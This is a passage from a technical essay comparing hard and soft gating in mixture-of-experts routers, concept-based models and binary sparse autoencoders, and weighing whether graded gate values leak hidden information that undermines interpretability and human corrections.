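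This test doesn't measure how much closing the magnitude channel hurts performance, because no version keeps its graded weights in use. MoLE, a soft-routing method, does keep them, and its best scores were 68.66 and 78.50. But it also adds a load-balancing loss, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the weights alone.

The subjects were also easy to tell apart. A small text classifier identified the right one more than 99% of the time, and using it to pick one adapter for the whole prompt worked slightly better than choosing one for every token. A choice among five adapters carries at most 2.3 bits, which was nearly all the information the gate needed to supply here. Choosing for every token helped when a prompt combined a mathematics problem with a reading question. On those prompts, hard routing for each token averaged 66.02 and the classifier 62.75, although the classifier was still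 better on the mathematics.

### When the experts learn together with the router

Muqeeth and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that straight-through gating did much worse when the experts were still learning. They inserted groups of new experts into two pretrained models. The language model had eight experts at each of 60 points and trained on eight language tasks. The image model had six experts at each of eight points and classified pictures in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. Each router made one choice per text or picture, not per token.

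Their own method, soft merging, avoids discrete choices by averaging the experts' parameters θ_i with the softmax weights p_i. The input then passes through one merged expert:

y = f(x; p_1θ_1 + … + p_nθ_n)

Every step has an ordinary gradient, and inference takes about as much compute as running one expert. The merged parameters depend on the exact gate weights, so the magnitudes of those weights can still carry hidden information.

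| Method | Language tasks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all experts' outputs, weighted by the router | 81.7 | 62.9 |
| Soft merging | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| One expert, trained by reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Top-1 with its softmax weight | 78.2 | 60.0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 77.9 | 58.5 |
| Expert assigned by task or picture style | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| A single expert, no routing | 78.4 | 59.0 |

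Straight-through gating did no better than a single expert with no router. In the image model, it sent most images to the same expert, so it gained little from having six experts. Muqeeth and colleagues left out load-balancing losses, which discourage a router from favoring one expert, because their datasets differed greatly in size and such losses tended to reduce accuracy.

The problem was less widespread across the language tasks than the average suggests. Soft merging scored 3.7 points higher than straight-through gating on average, but about four-fifths of that gap comes from one test of grammatical judgement, where soft merging scored 33.8 and straight-through gating 1.3. The average gap on the remaining tests is about 0.8 points. In the image model, soft merging was better for all six styles, by 2.2 to 4.3 points.

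Discrete choices alone don't explain the image result. Assigning each picture to an expert by its style is also a hard gate with a weight of one, and it came within 0.6 points of soft merging. That rule was given the style, but its result shows that a one-hot gate can work well on this task if the choices are good. Reinforcement learning also runs one expert with a weight of one. It treats a low loss as a reward for the choice, which gives an unbiased but noisy gradient. It beat straight-through gating by 1.5 points on images and 2.1 on language, so at least part of straight-through gating's shortfall comes from how its router learns.

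Soft merging is hard to use in large language models that route each token separately, because averaging the parameters again for every token would take about as much compute as running all the experts.

### Hard choices that stayed wrong

Two smaller comparisons also favour soft weights during training. *CoDiNet* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier whose gates run or skip each block of layers. The main version used ordinary Gumbel-softmax weights in training and rounded each gate to run or skip in use. A second round of training, with the routers fixed, reduced the mismatch between training and use. This version was more accurate than straight-through Gumbel-softmax in most cases on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

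Both versions use hard gates in the end, so the difference comes from training. The main version also shows that hard gates need not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network with these gates scored 94.47% while using 57% of the computation of the same network without gates, which scored 93.60%. The gated network has 54 blocks, so its run-or-skip choices could carry 54 bits per image, but it used only 276 different paths, which can carry at most 8.1 bits.

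In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, Pavlov (2026) tested routers on a much simpler problem. The input was two true-or-false values and a mode. In one mode the correct answer was true if exactly one value was true (XOR), and in the other it was true if both were (AND). The model had four fixed logical operations, including these two, and only had to learn how to route between them.

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax stopped at 88.5% accuracy, slightly above the 87.5% it would score by getting seven of the eight possible inputs right. A soft router using Sinkhorn normalisation, which repeatedly rescales a table of weights so that its columns sum to one, reached 100% within 100 steps, with or without an added term that encouraged it to spread its weights early in training. Pavlov attributes the difference to the straight-through router settling on a poor choice early and being unable to recover.

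The soft routers still spread their weights over several operations at the end, so they may have solved the problem by mixing operations, which a one-hot gate can't do. The Sinkhorn router also failed, scoring 87.3%, when Pavlov lowered its temperature too quickly. The main problem may therefore be committing too early, whether because of a hard gate or a fast temperature schedule.

### No best method for learned messages

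*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares five ways to train networks that send each other binary messages. Such messages raise the same problem as hard gates, because the gradient has to pass through a hard choice. Two of the methods add noise and send graded values during training: the discretise/regularise unit of Foerster and colleagues, and Gumbel-softmax. Two more add the same noise but send hard bits and use a straight-through gradient. The fifth is a straight-through estimator without noise. After training, all five send hard bits.

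In the matching games, each network receives a number and must decide whether all the networks received the same one. The small game has three networks and four possible numbers, and the large game has five networks and 256 possible numbers. In the navigation task, one network knows the destination and must guide another to it. In the last task, ten networks play a matching game with two possible numbers, but half the time one bit of a message flips on the way.

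| Task | Plain straight-through | Noisy sigmoid | Noisy sigmoid, hard bits | Gumbel-softmax | Gumbel-softmax, hard bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small matching game (maximum 3) | 2.999 | 2.924 | 2.944 | 2.685 | 2.906 |
| Large matching game (maximum 5) | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.59 | 4.76 |
| Navigation (closer to zero is better) | −32.2 | −22.3 | −30.0 | −21.5 | −24.2 |
| Matching with flipped bits (maximum 10) | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 9.84 |

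The plain estimator was best in both ordinary matching games and worst in the navigation task and the task with flipped bits, where it scored about as well as guessing. In the large matching game, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 rounds of training, while the noisy methods had barely begun to improve by 15,000. With noise, a network must first learn to produce large scores, because otherwise the noise determines the bit. But the noise also makes the networks try other messages, which Vanneste and colleagues think helped in the navigation task, and it prepares them for flipped bits.

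Comparing each noisy method with its hard-bit version isolates the effect of graded values in training. Hard bits raised the score in the large matching game by 0.07 for the noisy sigmoid and 0.18 for Gumbel-softmax. In the navigation task, they lowered it by 7.6 and 2.7, although scores varied a lot between runs. A receiver that gets hard bits from the start can learn the exact code it will use later, which helps when the networks must learn a shared code for 256 messages. Graded messages seem to make a useful code easier to find in the navigation task.

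### When the cost was small

Straight-through gating did the least harm when the experts were already trained and the right choice was easy to recognise, as with the LoRA adapters. If the experts are still learning, an early routing mistake can get worse. A one-hot gate gives unselected experts a weight of zero, so their parameters get no gradient from that input. The expert selected early improves and becomes more likely to be selected again. Frozen experts can't diverge in this way, and soft merging avoids the problem by training all the experts on every input.

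Freezing the experts doesn't guarantee that straight-through gating will work well. Pavlov's four logical operations were fixed, and the straight-through router still failed. The number of modules isn't a good predictor either. Yousefi and colleagues' logic networks made far more choices in total than Pavlov's model, also among fixed operations, yet straight-through training with noise worked well for them.

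These studies differ in their tasks, noise, training schedules and experts. To separate the causes, an experiment would need to compare soft and straight-through gates on the same set of experts, once with the experts trained alongside the router and once with them frozen. The experiments with LoRA adapters and soft merging also began with pretrained models, so they don't measure how much performance straight-through gating would lose in a large language model whose router and hundreds of experts learn together from the start.

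## Should graded gate values be removed? The argument premise by premise

Straight-through gates close the magnitude channel, and when the experts are frozen and well trained they can do so at little cost. That doesn't settle whether a designer should want it closed. The argument for removing graded gate values has four premises:

1. Gate magnitudes carry information that the selection doesn't show.
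2. A person who reads the gate as a choice therefore gets a misleading account of what the network did.
3. Binary gates make the network easier to understand.
4. The loss in performance is acceptable.

The parity experiment showed that the first premise holds for concept scores, and the same thing can happen in any gate whose exact value reaches later layers. The other three premises are less well supported.

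### When an on-or-off reading misleads

Recording a gate value of 0.73 as "expert A ran" is accurate, and it misleads only when someone treats it as everything the gate contributed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a way to test whether such a description is complete. If an explanation gives two values of a unit the same meaning, swapping one for the other shouldn't affect the network's performance. By that test, "on" fully describes gates at 0.73 and 0.95 only if the network performs equally well after the two inputs swap gate values.

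Many gates would fail for legitimate reasons. A router may blend two experts 70:30 because that mixture suits the input, and a record of which experts were selected omits the proportions. Other values measure a degree. In one of the small language models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code, the size of a single activation indicates how deeply a list is nested. Rounding that activation to on or off would discard the depth, even though its meaning is clear.

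Confidence is harder to classify. Suppose a concept score is well calibrated, so that 90% of the x-rays that score 0.9 really show bone spurs. The score still varies with whatever makes bone spurs easy to see, such as the sharpness of the image or the stage of the disease, so it carries information about those things that a later layer can use. A gate value can leak information in the same way, even if it means exactly what its designers say it means.

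Logging the exact value would help a little, since an auditor would see that 0.73 and 0.95 differ. But a router's weight has no agreed meaning, so the auditor would still have to find out what the difference meant.

### The case for benign leakage

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga presented the best-developed objection to treating leaked information as misleading. It starts from the fact that most lists of concepts are incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles from a list without "scales" can't be accurate unless the missing information reaches the answer some other way. The amount missing is I(Y;X|C), the information that the input X gives about the answer Y once the true concepts C are known.

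On this view, leakage is benign if each concept's representation Ĉ_i splits into a part C̄_i, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder R_i, and if two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

localisation: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i)

R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i stands for every concept except concept i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. Localisation requires a concept's own contribution to be in the part that people edit.

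To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss equal to the model's task error when every concept has its true value. Under some assumptions, including that corrections don't change the remainders, minimising this term is equivalent to maximising I(Y;R|C).

The main test used photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. The leaky model's final layer could use 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled units. For comparison, the final layer of a non-leaky model was trained only on the true values of the 22 attributes.

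| | Non-leaky model | Model with 500 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| Overlap with the non-leaky model's five largest weights | 4.45 (between two training runs) | 4.31 |

The last row shows how similarly the final layers use concepts, measured by how many of the five largest weights two models share for each species. The leaky model shared almost as many with a non-leaky model as two non-leaky models shared with each other. Without the added loss term, the overlap fell to 2.01. The leaky model also gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the field's usual measures, nobody has shown that this kind of leakage makes a model less interpretable.

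The accuracy result is strong, but comparing the models' five largest weights doesn't show how much the leaky model relies on its 500 extra units. On average, fewer than one of its five largest weights differs from the non-leaky model's, yet the extra units raised accuracy by 26 points. Many small weights can add up to more than five large ones. If the 22 concepts alone support no more than the non-leaky model's accuracy, removing the extra units would change at least a quarter of the leaky model's answers.

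Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list of attributes can't fully explain its predictions either. The list can't fully explain a bird's species, which also depends on attributes missing from it. But the argument is less convincing as a claim about the model, because a non-leaky model's answers follow from its 22 scores even when they are wrong. The leaky model is the better choice for identifying birds, though someone who needs to account for each answer has a reason to hesitate before using it.

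### What a correction does to a single number

The defence works best when the extra information has its own units, which nobody edits. A scalar gate has only one number for both the concept and the extra information. Suppose a wing-colour score is 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another, and a birdwatcher confirms the colour by setting the score to 1. Both scores become 1, so the model loses the difference between the species even though it had the wing colour right.

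Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a leaky model stays accurate under correction only if the corrections don't overwrite the leaked information. The same limit follows from the definition. Once a person has replaced the whole number with the true concept value, no remainder is left, so I(Y;R|C) is zero. Sufficiency can then hold only if I(Y;X|C) is also close to zero, which means the list of concepts was complete and the leak was unnecessary.

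An experiment on animal photographs, using 9 of 85 attributes, shows the effect. When training included the extra loss term, jointly trained models with one sigmoid score per concept did better than the non-leaky model without corrections, but their accuracy dropped as the number of corrections increased.

A designer could split the scalar in two, though nobody seems to have tried it. The rounded value would be the concept, and the distance from one half would be the remainder. Correcting a score of 0.93 would change it to 0.07, and confirming it would leave it unchanged. This would preserve the leaked information, but later layers would have to learn to use the mirrored values, and users would have to know not to confirm a score by typing 1.

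A router has no concept labels, so the selection would have to stand in for C and the weights for R. Sufficiency would then require the weights to carry everything about the answer that the selection lacks. That isn't necessary in a language model, because its later layers also have the residual stream. Overwriting is still a problem, though. A researcher who forces a router to use expert B has to choose a weight for it, and the Qwen3.6 experiments showed how badly a model can perform with weights of the wrong size.

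### Corrections that help at the end and hurt on the way

Separate units don't guarantee that corrections help. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can raise the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, nearly hold. For any concept error rate p below one half, they construct such a case where localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small.

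But the final layer learns to use the concept scores and the extra units together. For example, a model might miss a bone spur and score it 0, while an extra unit has learned to add 1 in such cases. The sum of 1 gives the correct grade. If a radiologist corrects the score to 1, the sum becomes 2 and the grade is wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the October paper by Verghese and colleagues, had already warned that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since much depends on how the final layer behaves. To measure how much, the new experiments used 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, drawn from a list of 312, and corrected the attributes in 512 different orders. With the earlier loss term, correcting all 50 attributes slightly reduced the task loss on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its value before any corrections.

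Verghese and colleagues then penalised each individual correction that increased the loss. This lowered the share to 51.4%, and species accuracy barely moved, from 78.21% to 78.11%. The harm was usually small with either term. The largest increase in loss along the way averaged 0.0054 with the earlier term and 0.0004 with the new one. Still, a doctor with limited time will correct two or three concepts rather than fifty, so the intermediate points are the ones that matter in practice.

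### Binary features and where the information went

Even if graded values are misleading, making them binary is only worthwhile if the result is easier to understand. The most direct test comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each weight is a gate on one dictionary vector, and people usually read it as a feature that is on or off.

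*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) raises the concern that the exact weights hide information that nobody can interpret. It describes a feature in an ordinary model that responded to documentation text in Python code over the top 70% of its range, but to many kinds of unrelated text in the lowest 30%. A person who looked only at strong activations would have called it a code feature.

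An ordinary sparse autoencoder with input x keeps the k largest weights:

output = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Quirke and colleagues added a step that replaces every positive weight with one:

output = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

They trained it with a straight-through estimator. Most of their experiments used transcoders, which have the same structure but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input.

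To score a feature, a language model wrote an explanation of it from 40 passages labelled with the feature's activations, then used the explanation to judge 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature. In SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, binary features scored at least as well as graded ones in every layer and at every value of k. However, the binary transcoders were less accurate than the graded ones and raised SmolLM2-135M's loss more when they replaced the real layer.

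The advantage also disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often the feature was on. On that measure, the binary features were often worse than the graded ones. A few very frequent features can change the result this way. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each on for 1% of tokens, while one feature scores 0.5 and is on for 50% of tokens. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by frequency is 0.77.

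The binary transcoders did learn such features. In one layer, the most frequent one was on for more than half of all tokens and had no evident meaning, whereas no graded feature was on for more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information a graded feature would have expressed in its weak activations moved into new features that are on most of the time and that nobody can interpret. They suspect, but say they can't prove, that some of this uninterpretability is impossible to remove.

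Information theory fits their hypothesis. A yes-or-no feature that is on for 1% of tokens can carry at most 0.08 bits per token, while one that is on for half of them can carry a full bit, about twelve times as much. If the weights can't vary, some of the information their magnitudes used to carry moves into the selection of features, and a feature that switches on and off often can hold more of it.

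Other results in the same paper favor binary features. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a model about twelve times larger, they scored higher even after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another), but this was a single training run. Binary features were also better for detecting particular concepts in three of the four layers tested (66.9 against 60.3 in one of them), though not in the first. However, the scores make features of both kinds look better than they are. One binary feature for words like "search" got a perfect score even though it stayed off for some uses of the word, because the test compared it only with random passages. Quirke and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes.

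### Penalising features that are always busy

If very frequent features are the problem, a designer can penalise them. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) include in the training loss the sum of −x log2 x over all features, where x is the share of a batch for which a feature is on. A feature on for half the batch adds 0.5 to the sum, and one on for 1% adds 0.07. A second penalty discourages features from switching on together.

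In tests on two small Llama models, this removed the very frequent features. In four of five settings, it also produced the most features with at least some interpretable meaning. In layer 11 of the smaller model, it produced 3,882, compared with 2,540 for an ordinary autoencoder that keeps the top k weights. However, the average interpretability score was lower, at 0.36 against 0.44. Cho and colleagues attribute this to complex features that are hard to describe in words. That is possible, but a sceptic could say that many of the extra features are simply hard to understand.

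They also note that a binary code may split a continuous attribute, such as colour, across several features. To undo some of this splitting, they tried combining groups of bits into one graded value before the output.

| Bits per value | Reconstruction error | Interpretable features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
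| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

Going from two levels to sixteen cuts the error by 40% and nearly halves the number of interpretable features. The average score changes little and, if anything, improves. Binary codes therefore don't have to produce very frequent features. But there is no evidence in this experiment that a feature with two levels is easier to understand than one with sixteen.

### Step functions in a small transformer

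Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested binary values in a network whose parts were already unusually easy to follow. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they then searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with all the others frozen at their average values. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with a similar loss.

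Next they put a step function at every unit in a circuit:

output = ℓ if the activation is below (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

To find starting values for ℓ and r, they tried thresholds a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each unit's range and took the average activation on either side. Training began with the activations unchanged and gradually sharpened the step. Using typical values for each unit instead of 0 and 1 avoids much of the scale problem that made the equal-weight tests on Qwen3.6 hard to interpret.

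Many circuits still worked with binary values, but the results were very noisy. Circuits from models with more total parameters generally worked better with binary values when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also helped, but it makes the circuits larger. A designer who wants units with two values may therefore have to accept more connections between them.

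Some units that resisted rounding were still easy to understand. The unit that tracks list depth has three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a list and inside a list within a list. An earlier part of the network detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. A later part compares this average with a threshold, which determines whether the network closes one list or two.

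From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model mistakenly close a nested list with a single bracket. The model made this mistake, and long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. They understood this graded value well enough to predict when it would fail, so a value doesn't have to be binary to be understandable. They still list graded values as a limitation of their method, because an explanation has to cover how strongly such a unit is active as well as when.

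The claim that binary gates make a network easier to understand is therefore too broad. Rounding removes one place where a feature can carry unexplained information, and often makes that feature easier to describe. But the network as a whole may be no easier to understand, because other features or the pattern of selections can carry the information instead. In one case, a selector encoded a digit in the position of a single pixel.

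### What a designer has to decide

How much binary gates reduce performance varies too much for a general answer, as the routing experiments showed. With all 112 bird attributes, rounding the scores lowered a jointly trained model's accuracy by about five points at most. With 22 attributes, a model given no information beyond the concepts was 26 points less accurate, but the model it was compared with had 500 extra units, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rounding alone. A network can gain more from an extra channel when the named concepts or selections provide less information to later layers.

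So the designer has to decide what the gate is for. If a doctor will correct it by hand, corrections will overwrite any information in its exact value. A binary gate has an advantage here because it holds nothing the doctor can't see. If a safety team only monitors the gates, it could log the exact values and test what they predict, without retraining the network. In most language models, the router exists to save computation and its readability is a by-product, so giving up performance to make it more readable would need a separate justification.

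The designer can also make some gates binary and leave others graded. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing binary and continuous features, because some concepts are a matter of degree and others aren't. The type of an opening quotation mark has only two values, so making it binary loses nothing, but list depth needs at least three values.

### A declared channel for the remainder

A designer can put the extra information in a separate channel instead of removing it, and measure how much the model relies on it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, study models that predict an answer from named concepts c and an unlabelled side channel z. They run each model in two modes. In default mode, z depends on the input as usual. In bottleneck mode, they replace z with something that doesn't depend on the input, such as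 its distribution over the whole training set, so the prediction can depend on the input only through the concepts.

Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer. A score of 60% means that switching off the side channel changes 40% of the answers. It is easier to grasp than a figure in bits, and Hoeffding's inequality puts a margin on it. With 1,000 test inputs, the measured score is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. (Debot and Marra's example gives 2 points, which is too narrow for the formula they use.)

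Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when they didn't need it. In one task, the model had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts already identified both digits. Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. With this penalty, models with a flexible final network solved the addition task from the concepts alone.

Models with a linear final layer were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and inaccurate. A linear layer can't compute some combinations of concepts, such as whether exactly one of two is true, so the side channel has to supply those combinations. A model can therefore rely on a side channel even when its list of concepts is complete.

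For photographs of celebrities, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear models correctly predicted whether a person was young 84.75% of the time with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The largest weights were on attributes such as grey hair when the penalty was used, but many were on unlabelled units when it wasn't.

Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrected concepts while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the answer. So the leaky bird model's response to corrections is weaker evidence that it is interpretable. Running that model in bottleneck mode would be a more direct test.

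A declared channel doesn't automatically close an undeclared one. If the concept scores stay graded, both modes receive their exact values, so the independence score can't detect a leak through them. Debot and Marra assume that the designer has dealt with such leaks separately. The penalty could make them worse, because a network penalized for using the side channel, but not for using the decimals of its concept scores, can reduce its penalty by moving information into the decimals. Rounding the gates would prevent this.

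| Design | Where extra information can travel | What happens to it when a person corrects a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Graded gates only | Exact values and selections | The correction overwrites the exact value |
| Binary gates only | Selections | The correction overwrites any code in that selection |
| Graded gates with a declared channel | Declared channel, exact values and selections | The part in the declared channel survives |
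| Binary gates with a declared channel | Declared channel and selections | The part in the declared channel survives |

Binary gates alone are the simplest of these options to describe, but the network can then carry information that its named units don't capture only through its selections, which are hard to audit for codes. A declared channel requires extra units and acknowledging how much of the answer depends on unnamed information. However, an auditor can switch the channel off and count the answers that change.

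The channel is easier to accept if its contents also have a plain meaning. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse transformers a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 2,048, about 4.2 million numbers. The table adjusts the next-token prediction using only the current token. It is dense, unlike the rest of the network, but its function is easy to explain. It improved the loss, and the sparse part of the network no longer had to memorise which tokens tend to follow which.

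A language model's router could use the same approach by giving every selected expert a weight of one and outputting a separate number for how strongly the experts' combined result should count. Replacing that number with its average would be the bottleneck mode, and the share of tokens whose top prediction stayed the same would be the independence score. No published study appears to have trained such a router. The equal-weight tests on Qwen3.6 don't show how well a router would do if trained from the start to separate the choice of experts from their strength.
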